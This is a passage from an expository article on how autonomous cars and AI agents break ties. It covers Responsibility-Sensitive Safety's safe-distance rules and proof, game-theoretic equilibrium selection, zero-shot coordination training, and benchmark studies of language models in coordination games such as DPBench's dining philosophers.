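*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)² / (2*b*) − *u*² / (2*B*)

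or zero if the formula gives a negative number. The symbols mean:

- *v* is the speed of the car behind, and *u* the speed of the car in front.
- *ρ* (rho) is the response time of the car behind.
- *a* is the most that the car behind accelerates during the response time.
- *b* is the gentlest braking that it uses after the response time.
- *B* is the hardest braking that it expects from the car in front.

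Suppose both cars drive at 15 m/s (54 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, *a* = 2 m/s², *b* = 4 m/s² and *B* = 8 m/s². During the response time, the car behind covers 7.5 + 0.25 = 7.75 m and speeds up to 16 m/s. It then needs 16²/8 = 32 m to stop. The car in front travels 15²/16 ≈ 14.06 m before it stops, which gives the car behind that much extra room. The gap must therefore be at least 7.75 + 32 − 14.06 ≈ 25.7 m.

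The formula compares only where the two cars stop, but that is enough to rule out a collision on the way. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022), an introduction to the logic behind the method, goes through the possible cases. Because *b* is smaller than *B*, the gap is smallest either at the start or when the car behind stops.

The minimum gap and the safety guarantee both depend on the chosen values. Hasuo quotes the same values as above except for a response time of 0.3 seconds, which reduces the gap to 20.9 m. With the earlier values, the gap would grow to 39.75 m if the car behind had to allow for the car in front stopping instantly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject that assumption because it would treat every car ahead as if it stood still, and traffic could not flow normally. But if *B* is set too low, the guarantee fails. A front car that brakes at 10 m/s² instead of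 8 stops in 2.8 m less distance. A follower that kept only the minimum gap, accelerated as hard as the rule allows during its response time, and then braked as gently as the rule allows would hit it at about 4.7 m/s (17 km/h).

### The proof and its assumptions

When the gap is smaller than *d*, the situation is dangerous and the car behind must respond properly. It may accelerate by at most *a* during the response time, and must then brake by at least *b* until the distance is safe again. If it stops while the situation is still dangerous, it must not start driving.

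The proof is an induction over time. It shows that after any safe moment, either the cars stay safe forever or they reach another safe moment without colliding in between.

1. The car behind first moves off at a safe moment, because the rules forbid it to start in a dangerous situation.
2. If the situation never becomes dangerous after that, there is no collision, since the gap has to become too small before it can disappear.
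3. If the situation does become dangerous, the gap at that instant is just large enough for the proper response. The car behind therefore either regains a safe distance or stops without hitting anything.
4. If it has stopped, it sets off again only when the distance is safe. In both cases the cars are back at a safe moment, and the argument repeats.

On a road with several lanes, two cars can collide only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways. They respond to whichever distance became unsafe last. Two cars side by side must stop drifting towards each other, while a car that comes up behind another must brake. The same induction then works for every pair of cars.

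A car works out its response to each neighbouring vehicle separately and obeys the strictest limit. This works because the responses never contradict each other. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a rule that would make a car speed up when another approached fast from behind. Under that rule, a car might have to accelerate and brake at the same time. Engineers would then have to examine all the vehicles together, which takes far more computation and a different kind of proof.

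The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- Everybody keeps within the limits that others expect. The car in front never brakes harder than *B*, and the car behind reacts within *ρ* and can really brake at *b*, even on a wet or icy road.
- Everybody starts from a safe situation and responds properly from then on. The fifth rule gives some protection against people who don't, since it requires an evasive manoeuvre if a safe one exists, but sometimes none does.
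- The car perceives the others correctly and its equipment works. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat errors in sensing separately, and aim to make them rare by having independent systems detect each object.
- Whatever the car cannot see behaves reasonably. A driver who passes a building at a junction may assume that hidden cars are not approaching at an extreme speed.

The last assumption can lead to a collision for which nobody involved is to blame. Suppose a car follows another at a safe distance, and the car in front swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary vehicle. The follower cannot stop in time and hits the stationary vehicle. The follower was entitled to assume that the car in front was keeping a safe distance from anything ahead. The car that swerved broke the rules but was not in the collision, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that responsibility is unclear in this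 case. Their utopia theorem still holds, because the car that swerved would have braked in time if everybody had complied.

### What "provably safe" can mean

A 2024 exchange shows how easily people read more into this theorem than it contains. David Manheim (2024), in *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, used RSS to argue that mathematical guarantees can be useful for machines in the physical world. He proposed building the car's control system on verified basic software and using sensors with known failure rates. A neural network could drive the car, but a simpler program would block any command that broke the RSS rules. He originally wrote that if all cars followed the rules, they would have accidents only when their sensors were wrong.

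A commenter, whom Manheim calls Oliver, replied that RSS proves no such thing. The road may be more slippery than the car estimates, or the car may misunderstand the layout of a road that its sensors record correctly. He argued that the proof applies to a very simplified world, and that the two sides of the debate disagree about whether it carries over to real roads. He also complained that the rules ignore pedestrians, but the paper by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues has a section on them. It gives pedestrians priority on residential streets and, in one example, requires a car to be able to stop half a metre from a person standing in the road. Oliver was right, though, that the guarantee depends on what pedestrians do. A car with a green light may assume that someone waiting at a red light will stay on the pavement, and it is not responsible if that person steps out too late for it to stop.

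Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, objected more generally that nobody can prove safety in an open world. A car will meet things its designers did not foresee, from new kinds of personal vehicle to kangaroos, and it can act cautiously only if it recognises that it does not know what they will do. He thinks nobody can guarantee that it will recognise this. He suggested speaking of "provable safety modulo assumptions", meaning safety given a stated list of assumptions, and measuring progress by how far engineers can shorten the list.

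Manheim adopted the phrase in his title. He had claimed that the cars would only "have" accidents if their sensors failed, and he changed "have" to "cause". He also added conditions, including that no pedestrian jumps out where the car cannot avoid a collision and that no lightning or meteor strikes. He maintained that he had meant this narrower guarantee, and that nobody can reasonably expect more of a careful driver. Another commenter doubted that the word "cause" was clear enough to support the guarantee. If a car slides on ice, the city may be at fault for not salting the road. RSS avoids the question of cause by defining responsibility as a failure to respond properly. This definition makes the theorem possible, but a court doesn't have to assign blame the same way.

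The amended claim is close to Hasuo's earlier presentation of RSS. He defines a safety rule as a condition that the car can check immediately, such as the minimum gap, paired with a proper response. Whenever the condition holds, the response must avoid a collision. The proof may assume that other vehicles behave responsibly, but the designer must also show that the car behaves responsibly towards them. Because the five principles are informal, Hasuo can give only an informal argument for this second part. He thinks a world without accidents is unrealistic because human drivers will break the rules, but that RSS could help determine who is liable.

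This division of duties works only if manufacturers make the same assumptions, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulation to set the values. Mobileye reports that the China ITS Industry Alliance approved a standard, 0116-2019, that uses RSS to define minimum safe distance, dangerous situations and proper response. The IEEE also approved a proposal for a standard on safety in automated vehicles' decisions, IEEE 2846, and Hasuo calls the efforts to use RSS there particularly notable. But industry standards are not laws, and a shared definition of safe distance helps only if manufacturers also agree on the numbers that go into it.

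### Who goes when neither car has priority

At junctions, RSS takes priority from signs, lights and the layout of the road. Two cars on crossing routes are at a safe distance in any of these circumstances:

- Any car without priority can still stop before it enters the other's route.
- One car is far enough ahead that the other can stay behind it, even if the leading car brakes hard.
- The two cars cannot reach the place where their paths cross at the same time.

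If the distance between two cars becomes unsafe, the proper response depends on what had kept them safe until then. If they were safe because the car without priority could stop, that car must brake and the car with priority can drive normally. If they were safe because one car was well ahead, that car can drive normally and the other must brake. If only the difference in timing kept them apart, both must brake.

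Under the third rule, right of way is given, not taken, so a driver with priority must not cause a crash by insisting on it. A green light, for example, gives a route priority over one with a red light, but it does not entitle a driver to hit a car stuck in the junction.

In the crossing game, two cars approach at the same speed from the same distance, and neither route has priority. Under these definitions, neither car is ahead and they would arrive together, so both must brake. They do not collide, but once they have stopped, neither has a duty to start moving again.

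A small lead does not help either. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider two cars 20 m and 20.1 m from a junction, so close that their order is uncertain. They argue that the order matters only when one car is a safe distance ahead of the other, and then it is obvious. Like a safety margin on the measured lead, this condition prevents a collision between nearly level cars but does not determine which of them goes.

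In the passing game, two cars that meet head-on in the same lane must both brake, and the one driving against the lane's proper direction should brake harder. If both drive at 15 m/s with the values used earlier, and both brake at 4 m/s², each needs 39.75 m to stop, so they must start responding by the time they are 79.5 m apart. Once they have stopped, each may stay where it is or back away. RSS prevents the collision, but it doesn't specify which side they should pass on, so they can remain at a standstill.

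Car parks have no lanes, so RSS compares the paths each car could take if it braked with those it could take if it continued. If only one car can avoid the other by braking, that car must brake and the other must continue, so their positions determine which one yields. In most other dangerous situations, including symmetrical ones, both cars must brake. After both have stopped, each may drive only away from the other. Two cars that want the same parking space can both comply by staying where they are.

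At a junction, even clear priority does not guarantee that anyone moves, because the car with priority is allowed to drive but not required to. Each car also considers its neighbours separately, so it cannot detect a ring of cars waiting for one another, such as four cars that each give way to the car on their right.

### A duty that somebody be given the right of way

In *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2020) translated some of the RSS rules into deontic logic, the logic of obligations and permissions, and identified the missing duty. The third rule forbids a car to take the right of way but does not require any car to give it. If all the cars obey and none gives way, traffic comes to a standstill. They therefore proposed adding "and some car is given the right-of-way".

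This was hard to state precisely. The first attempt required each car to ensure that it does not proceed unless all the others have given way. But a car that slides into the junction on a wet road cannot help proceeding, so it could meet this obligation only by making all the others give way, and it has no control over them. The final version requires each car to ensure that it does not proceed while it lacks the right of way, and requires the group of cars to ensure that one of its members gets it.

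The second part is an obligation of the group, and it does not specify which car has the right of way. Programming that obligation into each car is not enough, because identical cars would still need a tie-breaker to decide which one goes.

The RSS designers also wanted cars not to wait forever for a perfect gap. In 2020, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas formalized this as an obligation on a car that wants to change lanes. In their revised analysis, *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), they made it a permission, so a car may drive assertively without breaking any rule but may also hold back. This is probably closer to what the designers meant, but it does not ensure that cars make progress.

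They also criticize RSS for allowing a car to contribute to a crash between two other cars, because each car considers only collisions between itself and others. If a driver brakes repeatedly, the car behind might do the same, and a third car might then run into the second. This is consistent with the utopia theorem, since the third car would have stopped in time if it had kept the required distance. But the criticism matters in ordinary traffic, where many drivers follow too closely and a considerate driver would take that into account.

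How much traffic such caution can cost depends on how engineers put the rules into practice. Xing, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *A Right-of-Way Based Strategy to Implement Safe and Efficient Driving*, simulated a four-way junction without signals and compared three strategies:

- Under what they call the RSS strategy, cars do not communicate. The closest car goes first, and only one car may be in the junction at a time, because no car knows where the others intend to go.
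- Under their own strategy, cars tell each other their intentions and settle conflicts in pairs. Two cars may cross together.
- Under cooperative driving, a program plans the passing order for all the cars in a wide area.

Vehicles arrived at random on each arm, 200 m from the centre, with left turns, right turns and straight runs in the ratio 3:3:4. The speed limit was 10 m/s for going straight and 5 m/s for turning. Xing and colleagues set the response time at one second and let braking range from 2 to 6 m/s². They recorded the average delay and how many vehicles got through in 20 minutes.

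Under the RSS strategy, congestion formed when 200 vehicles an hour arrived in each lane, or one every 4.5 seconds at the junction as a whole. The average delay at that rate was already 20 seconds. Congestion formed at 400 vehicles an hour under the researchers' own strategy and at 600 under cooperative driving. Raising the arrival rate from 400 to 800 hardly changed the number of cars that got through under the RSS strategy, because the junction was already blocked.

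These figures are for one cautious version of RSS. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues let two cars enter a junction together if they cannot reach the crossing point at the same time. A car that does not know another's route must allow for every route the other might take, so without communication it may often have to wait. Even so, a version that let more cars cross together would probably have shorter queues than the simulated one.

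Xing and colleagues also point out that the RSS strategy cannot resolve a tie, such as four cars equally far from the junction. They derived this from the rule that the closest car goes first, and did not measure how often ties occur. Exact ties would be very rare with vehicles arriving at random times, so the long delays in the simulation came mainly from sending cars through one by one.

Their own strategy adds an order of precedence. Cars going straight go before those turning left, and those turning left go before those turning right. Among cars with the same intention, the one closer to the point of conflict goes first. If everything else is equal, cars in two particular lanes go before cars in two others.

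RSS can rule out collisions among road users who stay within its limits, provided that the sensors work and manufacturers use matching parameter values. To ensure that cars also get through, the designer must add a rule or signal that picks which car goes, and require that car to move once its way is clear. The designer must also check that all the cars that can arrive together will make progress, as in protocols that come with a proof of progress.

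## Can the agents reason their way to the same equilibrium?

Suppose two cars that have never met reach a junction at the same time, and no rule or signal determines which goes first. Each knows the payoffs and knows that the other knows them. They could coordinate using only that information if both applied a principle that picked out one equilibrium. Game theorists have proposed several such principles. These can work when the cars differ in a way both can see, but they do not resolve an exact tie.

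### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten set out the two best-known principles for choosing among equilibria in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988). One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if it is better for at least one player and worse for none. Risk dominance compares what the players would lose by leaving each equilibrium. In a game with two players and two actions, the equilibrium with the larger product of the players' losses from deviating alone risk-dominates the other. A player that would lose a lot by deviating has reason to do so only if it strongly doubts that its partner will stick to the equilibrium.

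Payoff dominance and risk dominance can select different equilibria. Suppose two robots can each help to carry a heavy crate or do a small job alone. If both carry, each gets 10, and if both work alone, each gets 5. If only one tries to carry, it gets 0 and the other gets 9. Carrying together payoff-dominates working alone. But a robot that abandons the crate while its partner carries loses only 1, so the product of the two robots' losses is 1. A robot that abandons the small job while its partner works alone loses 5, so the product is 25. Working alone is therefore risk-dominant. A robot that thinks its partner is equally likely to do either can expect 5 from carrying and 7 from working alone. Harsanyi and Selten gave payoff dominance priority in such cases, but Harsanyi changed his mind in 1995 and relied on risk dominance.

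Neither principle settles the crossing game. Each pure equilibrium is better for one car and worse for the other, so neither payoff-dominates. If A goes and B waits, A would lose 2 by waiting instead (from 0 to −2) and B would lose 99 by going (from −1 to −100). The product of these losses is 198 in both pure equilibria, so neither risk-dominates. Harsanyi and Selten's theory must treat identical players alike, which leaves the mixed equilibrium, in which the cars nearly always wait and crash about once in 2,550 encounters. The passing game has the same problem, since the product is 100 × 100 for each side of the road.

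A difference in costs changes this. Suppose delay is five times as costly for A, so that A gets −5 when it waits alone and −10 when both wait. The losses are now:

| Equilibrium | A's loss from deviating | B's loss from deviating | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A goes, B waits | 10 | 99 | 990 |
| A waits, B goes | 95 | 2 | 190 |

Risk dominance selects the equilibrium in which A goes. That also keeps the total loss from delay down, since the car that waits is the one that loses less by waiting.

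In theory, even a 1% difference in urgency is enough. If delay is *k* times as bad for A as for B, the products are 198*k* and 200 − 2*k*, so A should go whenever *k* is greater than 1. In practice, both cars must know enough about each other's urgency to agree on whose is greater, and B cannot see that A is taking somebody to hospital. If each car knows only its own urgency and assumes that the other's is ordinary, two urgent cars will both go. Asking the cars to report their urgency does not solve the problem, because a car's owner gains by exaggerating.

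### When the two cars measure slightly different things

In *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (1993), the economists Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme showed that when each player observes the payoffs with a small error of its own, the errors can in theory leave only one equilibrium.

Suppose the payoffs at a junction depend on how far car A is ahead of car B, and each car measures this lead with a small error. If A measures a very long lead, it can go whatever B does. If B measures a slightly shorter lead, A may well have measured one long enough to go, so B waits. A can infer this, so it goes at a somewhat shorter lead too. The same reasoning also works from the cases in which B is far ahead, and the two chains of reasoning meet in the middle. Carlsson and van Damme proved that in games with two players and two actions, this process selects the risk-dominant equilibrium as the errors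 become very small. The proof requires extreme cases in which one action is best regardless of what the other player does, because each chain of reasoning starts from such a case.

At the junction, this means that the car ahead goes, but the cars can still fail when they are nearly level. Suppose their payoffs are then close to those in the crossing game, every small lead is equally likely, and each car's measurement error is spread evenly up to one metre either way. When A measures a lead exactly at its threshold for going, going and waiting must have the same expected payoff, so the chance that B goes must be 2/101. In the symmetric solution, each car goes only if it measures a lead of more than about 0.8 m. If the cars are exactly level, each has a 10% chance of measuring such a lead, so both wait about 81% of the time, only one goes about 18% of the time, and they collide about 1% of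 the time.

The joint-safety test showed that a margin of one metre would have ruled out the collision. Cars that maximise their average payoff choose a smaller margin because it saves them time. Better sensors would make such encounters rarer by narrowing the range of leads in which the cars can disagree, but two exactly level cars would still collide 1% of the time.

### Allowing for a partner that does not play its part

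Global games deal with errors about the situation, while *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport* (Lanzetti, Fricker and colleagues, 2025) deals with uncertainty about what the other agents will do, whatever its cause. In a strategically robust equilibrium, each agent assumes that the others may depart from their equilibrium strategies by up to a set amount, *ε*, and chooses the strategy whose worst-case average payoff is highest. If the other agent has two actions, an *ε* of 0.03 means that its probability of choosing either one may be off by up to three percentage points. At *ε* = 0 the result is an ordinary Nash equilibrium, and at the largest values each agent chooses the strategy that guarantees it the best average payoff whatever the others do.

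The main example is a father and daughter who want to cross a street as an automated car approaches. The car can maintain its speed, decelerate or stop, and the family can wait or cross. The car gains the most if it maintains its speed while the family waits, less if it decelerates, and nothing if it stops. If it maintains its speed and the family crosses, the payoffs are −50 for the car and −100 for the family. Both lose much less in a collision after the car has slowed down.

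The game has two pure Nash equilibria. In one, the car maintains its speed and the family waits, and in the other, the car stops and the family crosses. There is also a mixed one. If both sides instead secure what they can alone, the car stops and the family waits, so nobody moves. Lanzetti and colleagues calculated which equilibria remain as *ε* increases:

| *ε* | Equilibria in which neither side chooses at random |
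|---|---|
| Below 0.03 | Car maintains speed, family waits; or car stops, family crosses |
| 0.03 to 0.11 | Car decelerates, family waits; or car stops, family crosses |
| 0.11 to 0.65 | Car decelerates, family waits |
| 0.66 and above | Car stops, family waits |

The mixed equilibrium also disappears at 0.11. Between 0.11 and 0.65, the only equilibrium is one in which the car slows down and the family lets it pass. This is not a Nash equilibrium, because if the family were certain to wait, the car would do better to maintain its speed. But once about 3% of pedestrians step out, slowing down gives the car a higher average payoff than maintaining its speed, and the payoff varies less. Lanzetti and colleagues suggest that most human drivers would slow down too, but they offer no driving data to support this.

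The method picks out a single outcome here because the car has a moderate action, which the crossing game lacks. In that game, the definition leaves both equally good pure equilibria in place as long as *ε* is below 2/101, so it doesn't determine which car goes. Above that value, both cars switch directly to the cautious lottery and go only once in 101 encounters.

Caution does help both players in some games with a similar structure. In Lanzetti and colleagues' free-rider game, each player receives 1 if at least one of them pays for a shared good, and paying costs 0.4. A cautious player pays, which benefits the other, and for moderate values of *ε* both earn more on average than in the mixed Nash equilibrium. At a junction, the cautious action is to wait, which helps only if the other car goes.

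A designer could give the cars a middle option, such as rolling forward slowly enough to stop. Even then, a robust equilibrium maximises an average payoff. In the pedestrian example, the car that decelerates can still hit somebody who steps out. The equilibrium includes that risk because slower collisions carry a smaller penalty.

### Choosing what stands out

People often coordinate by using details that a payoff table leaves out. The economist Thomas Schelling collected examples in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked people where and when they would meet a stranger in New York if the two could not communicate, and the most common answer was noon at Grand Central Terminal. The terminal stood out, and people expected it to stand out to others, although the payoffs did not favour it. Schelling called such a solution a focal point.

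The best argument for focal points is that people match more often than they would by chance. Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994) tested this in *The Nature of Salience* with two groups of about 90 people each. One group answered a list of open questions however they liked. The other group answered the same questions but earned money for matching an unknown partner's answer. The table gives the most common answer in each group.

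| Question | Free to answer anything | Paid to match |
|---|---|---|
| Name a year | 1971 (8%) | 1990, the current year (61%) |
| Name a flower | Rose (35%) | Rose (67%) |
| Name a colour | Blue (39%) | Red (59%) |
| Write a positive number | 7 (11%) | 1 (40%) |
| Heads or tails | Heads (76%) | Heads (87%) |

When choosing colours and numbers, people who wanted to match seem to have looked for an answer that others would also recognise as the one to choose. They did not simply give their own favourite, or even the other group's. For example, blue was the more popular colour, but red was the more popular choice for matching.

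These rates are impressive for strangers but far too low for driving safely. Two people who are paid to name the same flower both say "rose" about 45% of the time. Even on heads or tails, they fail to match about 23% of the time. If drivers in the passing game had only the sense that one side stands out, about 23% of head-on encounters would end in a collision.

The main objection is that the logic of the game does not make the focal choice rational. Choosing red is right only if the other person will choose it too, and that person faces the same question. Which choice stands out also depends on how the problem is described and on shared experience. A theory that cannot identify the focal point beforehand is of little use to an engineer who must specify a car's behaviour, particularly if the other car comes from another company.

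The crossing game adds a difficulty because one car must go while the other waits. If one car is red and the other is blue, both may notice the red one without agreeing whether it should go or wait. A feature settles which car goes first only if it both singles out a car and suggests what that car should do. Being closer to the junction does this better than being red, because the closer car can clear the junction sooner.

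### Asking what "we" should do

Philosophers and economists have proposed another answer, called team reasoning. An agent that reasons this way works out the best plan for the group and carries out its own part, rather than asking what it should do given the other's likely choice. Michael Bacharach developed the idea in *Interactive Team Reasoning* (1999), and Robert Sugden in *The Logic of Team Reasoning* (2003).

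The best argument for team reasoning comes from games like Regan's two buttons. Almost anybody would push, but best-response reasoning justifies pushing only for someone who already expects the other player to push. A team reasoner compares plans for the pair, sees that both pushing gives 10 and neither pushing gives 6, and pushes. Team reasoners also have a reason to choose focal points, since "choose the one that stands out" is a better plan for the pair than "choose anything".

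The main objection to team reasoning is that it assumes what it needs to explain. A player who carries out its part of the best plan does well only if the other player is also reasoning as a member of the team, and nothing in the game guarantees this. The evidence on whether people reason this way is mixed. In *Explaining Focal Points* (2010), Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues compared team reasoning with a rival theory, in which people guess which option others would pick if they didn't think about it, then respond to that guess. One of their two experiments supported team reasoning and the other supported the rival theory.

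Two cars that run the same program can both reason as a team, but in the crossing game they still find two equally good plans. Even a unique best plan can fail if the group is large. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990) demonstrated this in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Groups of 14 to 16 people played a game in which each person chose a whole number from 1 to 7 without communicating. A higher number meant more effort, and the benefit depended on the lowest effort in the group. Each person earned

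$0.60 + $0.20 × (lowest number in the group) − $0.10 × (own number)

If everybody chose 7, each player earned $1.30, and if everybody chose 1, each earned $0.70. Any number is an equilibrium if everybody chooses it, because a player who alone chooses a higher number wastes effort, and one who alone chooses a lower number loses more in benefit than they save in effort. All the players prefer the equilibrium at 7, so players who follow either payoff dominance or team reasoning would choose 7. But a player who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned only $0.10.

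In the first round, about 31% of the 107 participants chose 7 and only 2% chose 1. The groups then learned the lowest number and played again. By the tenth round, 72% chose 1. When Van Huyck and colleagues instead had people play repeatedly in fixed pairs, most pairs reached 7.

Group size may matter so much because each player has to rely on all the others. If the only choices were 1 and 7, choosing 7 would be the better choice only if the chance that everybody else chose 7 was above one half. A player with one partner would need to be just over 50% confident in that partner, while a player with 14 others who choose independently would need to be more than 95% confident in each of them. A traffic plan that works only if every vehicle does its part has the same weakness, and if a few agents doubt the others and choose more safely, everybody else can become cautious too.

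### Agents trained with copies of themselves

Engineers can also train a program through self-play, in which it improves by playing a game many times with a copy of itself. This can produce excellent teamwork, but the two copies learn each other's habits as well as the game. An agent from a separate training run may have learned different habits that work just as well with its own copy. Zero-shot coordination is the task of succeeding with such an unfamiliar partner on the first attempt.

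*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers and earn a reward only if they choose the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Agents trained by self-play settle on one of the nine because the reward is higher. Which of the nine they settle on depends on chance during training, so two separately trained agents match only about one time in nine. They would do much better to choose the 0.9 lever, since it is the only one they can both identify.

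Other-Play, their training method, finds that lever. It identifies which parts of a game the rules treat alike, such as the nine equal levers, and randomly relabels them for one of the two copies during training. A habit like "pull the third lever" then stops working, because the third lever for one copy may be the seventh for the other. Only strategies that still work after the relabelling earn high scores.

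Hu, Lerer and colleagues tested Other-Play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and give each other limited hints. Agents trained by a strong self-play method scored about 24 out of 25 with copies of themselves, but only about 2.5 with agents from other training runs. An additional training task raised the score with agents from other runs to about 18, and adding Other-Play raised it to about 22. Agents trained with both scored about 16 with human partners, compared with about 9 for the self-play agents.

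In the passing game, however, Other-Play treats left and right as interchangeable and cannot settle on either. If the cars can also stop, it will favour stopping. In the crossing game, if the cars' positions are also interchangeable, the best it can find is a lottery like the one in which each car goes about 1.5% of the time. Other-Play prevents an agent from relying on an arbitrary habit that a stranger may not share, but it cannot break a tie when nothing in the situation distinguishes the options.

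Other-Play also depends on designers agreeing about what counts as interchangeable. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) found in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* that Other-Play can have several best solutions that are incompatible with one another. Separate training runs may still learn different ones, so the problem of selecting an equilibrium becomes one of selecting a training result. The researchers added a rule for choosing among these solutions.

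Others have tried to prepare agents for a wider range of partners. In *Trajectory Diversity for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021), Lupu, Cui and colleagues train a group of agents to behave differently from one another, then train an agent to play well with all of them. This requires no list of symmetries, but it prepares the agent only for partners that resemble some member of the group. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), Carroll, Shah and colleagues showed that agents trained on a model of human play worked better with people in a cooking game than agents trained by self-play. Data about human drivers may therefore be more useful to cars that must meet them than additional practice with copies of themselves.

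### Language models in games with two good answers

Large language models are programs that learn to produce text from large amounts of text. Developers do not usually train them together on a particular coordination game, but because they have all learned from human writing, they might share some of the human sense of what stands out. Several research groups have tested how well they coordinate.

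In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 and two older OpenAI models play ten-round games with one another. One was the Battle of the Sexes, in which two players choose between football and ballet and earn nothing if they choose differently. If both choose football, the first player gets 10 and the second gets 7. If both choose ballet, the payoffs are reversed. Like the crossing game, it has two pure equilibria, and each player prefers a different one. But the worst outcome is earning nothing, which is less disastrous than a crash.

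GPT-4 did well against partners that always chose the same option. It failed to coordinate with a partner that alternated between the two options, as people often do to share the benefit fairly. GPT-4 chose its own preferred option every time, so the players' choices matched in only half of the rounds. This happened with every combination of labels and currencies tested. GPT-4 coordinated better, including with human players, when it was asked to predict the other player's move before choosing its own.

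The models in that study are now several generations old. *FAIRGAME* (2025), a framework for running games between language models, used somewhat newer ones in a repeated Battle of the Sexes. In the first round, the closest test of reasoning without a history, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large tended to choose opposing options, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched more often. By the last round, Claude 3.5 Sonnet coordinated almost perfectly and GPT-4o moderately well, but Llama 3.1 was still largely uncoordinated. Repetition therefore helped some models recover from a bad start, but it cannot undo a collision between cars.

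#### Do the models find the same focal points?

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on questions that Bardsley and colleagues had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each human experiment had 14 multiple-choice questions and about 50 participants. The instructions told participants to pick any answer, guess what a partner would pick, or coordinate with a partner. The researchers asked each model every question 90 times, with the options in three orders. They measured success by the chance that two randomly chosen respondents gave the same answer, adjusted for the number of options.

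In the main comparison of seven openly available models, the models matched each other more often than people did when the instruction was simply to pick. Similar models can match without coordinating, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. When the task was to coordinate, the models remained competitive on the Amsterdam questions, but people did clearly better on the Nottingham ones. There, the models tended to choose central options, while people used a wider range of cues, including cultural ones.

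Aharon and colleagues varied how long two of the models reasoned before answering, and found that longer reasoning did not clearly improve results and sometimes made them worse. The larger model often wrote an elaborate justification and then chose the first option on the list. Since the order of the list was random, two copies that did this could easily choose different answers. Asking for the option most culturally relevant to humans worked much better, and with that prompt the models matched or outperformed people. Asking for the most salient option had little effect.

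A second game in the study is closer to the crossing game. In the Bargaining Table, two players sit at different positions on a nine-by-nine board with several disks. For each disk, each player independently states which of them should have it. If they agree, that player gets the disk's value. If both claim it, or both leave it to the other, each loses 20% of its value. A disk is like a junction that only one player can use, although the penalty is the same whether both claim it or both yield. With *k* disks there are 2*ᵏ* pure equilibria, one for each way of dividing the disks between the players.

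Each disk is usually closer to one of the players, which gives them a visible difference in position. Aharon and colleagues paired the models' choices with those of students from an earlier experiment. GPT-oss-120B, the larger of two open models from OpenAI, performed about as well as a fixed strategy that gives each disk to the closer player. With the plain instructions, it earned 28.5 points on average and its human partners earned 32.0. The smaller model earned almost the same, but its human partners earned only 18.8. Longer reasoning again made no reliable difference. The larger model's success suggests that language models can use an obvious asymmetry to assign roles, at least when mistakes do little harm.

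#### Five models reach for five forks

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) uses the dining philosophers problem to test how language models handle simultaneous claims to a shared resource. Five copies of a model play the philosophers, with forks in place of chopsticks. At each of up to 30 steps, a copy can take the left fork, take the right fork, put down what it holds, or wait. It sees only the forks next to it. If two copies reach for the same fork, the lower-numbered one gets it, so they cannot collide. The standard instructions explain the goal but do not suggest a way to coordinate.

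The researchers ran 20 or 30 episodes for each model and added an agent that acted at random. They counted an episode as a deadlock if at any step every fork was taken and nobody had two, or if the group ran out of time before eating enough.

| Agent | Deadlock, all act at once | Deadlock, one acts at a time | Meals per step, all act at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 13% | 0% | 0.30 |
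| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0% | 0.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 60% | 0.46 |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 25% | 0.44 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0% | 0.27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0% | 0.15 |

When all the agents acted at once, every language model deadlocked more often than the random agent, though the samples are too small to be confident that GPT-5.2's true rate is higher. Acting at random helps here because it keeps the copies from doing the same thing. The measure is also strict, since it counts a group as deadlocked even if an agent could have put a fork down at the next step. Three of the models served more meals than the random agent despite deadlocking more often.

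Taking turns removed the deadlocks for most agents, but not for Claude Opus 4.5 or Grok 4.1. In the deadlocked episodes, Claude Opus 4.5 chose to wait in about 36% of its actions, and the group often ran out of time. The turn schedule broke the tie between its copies, but they did not always use it to move.

Hasan and BusiReddyGari then changed the conditions for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model with the most deadlocks. Telling it to think about what the other philosophers would do reduced its deadlock rate from 90% to 5%. This is the best evidence in these studies that agents can reason their way out of a tie. It is compatible with the finding that longer reasoning does not help with focal points, because the tasks differ. A philosopher who expects everybody to reach for a fork can hold back for a step and see what happens, while a player in a one-shot matching game gets no second chance. The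 hardware-like rule for contested forks also makes trying this harmless.

Letting the copies exchange one round of messages before each action left the deadlock rate at 87%. With three rounds, there were no deadlocks in 20 episodes, but this took four to five times as many calls to the model. Identical agents may well make identical proposals in the first round, and they need further rounds to respond to one another. Deadlocks were also less common at a larger table, occurring in only 10% of episodes with ten philosophers, probably because a deadlock requires all ten to hold exactly one fork at the same time.

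Two other instructions also eliminated deadlock, each over 20 episodes. One was to delay the first move at random, but the philosophers then served only 0.28 meals per step. The other was for even-numbered philosophers to reach right first and odd-numbered ones to reach left, which raised the figure to 0.73. The copies then no longer had to work out who should do what, because their numbers gave them different roles.

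## Fix the choice in advance: conventions and priority rules

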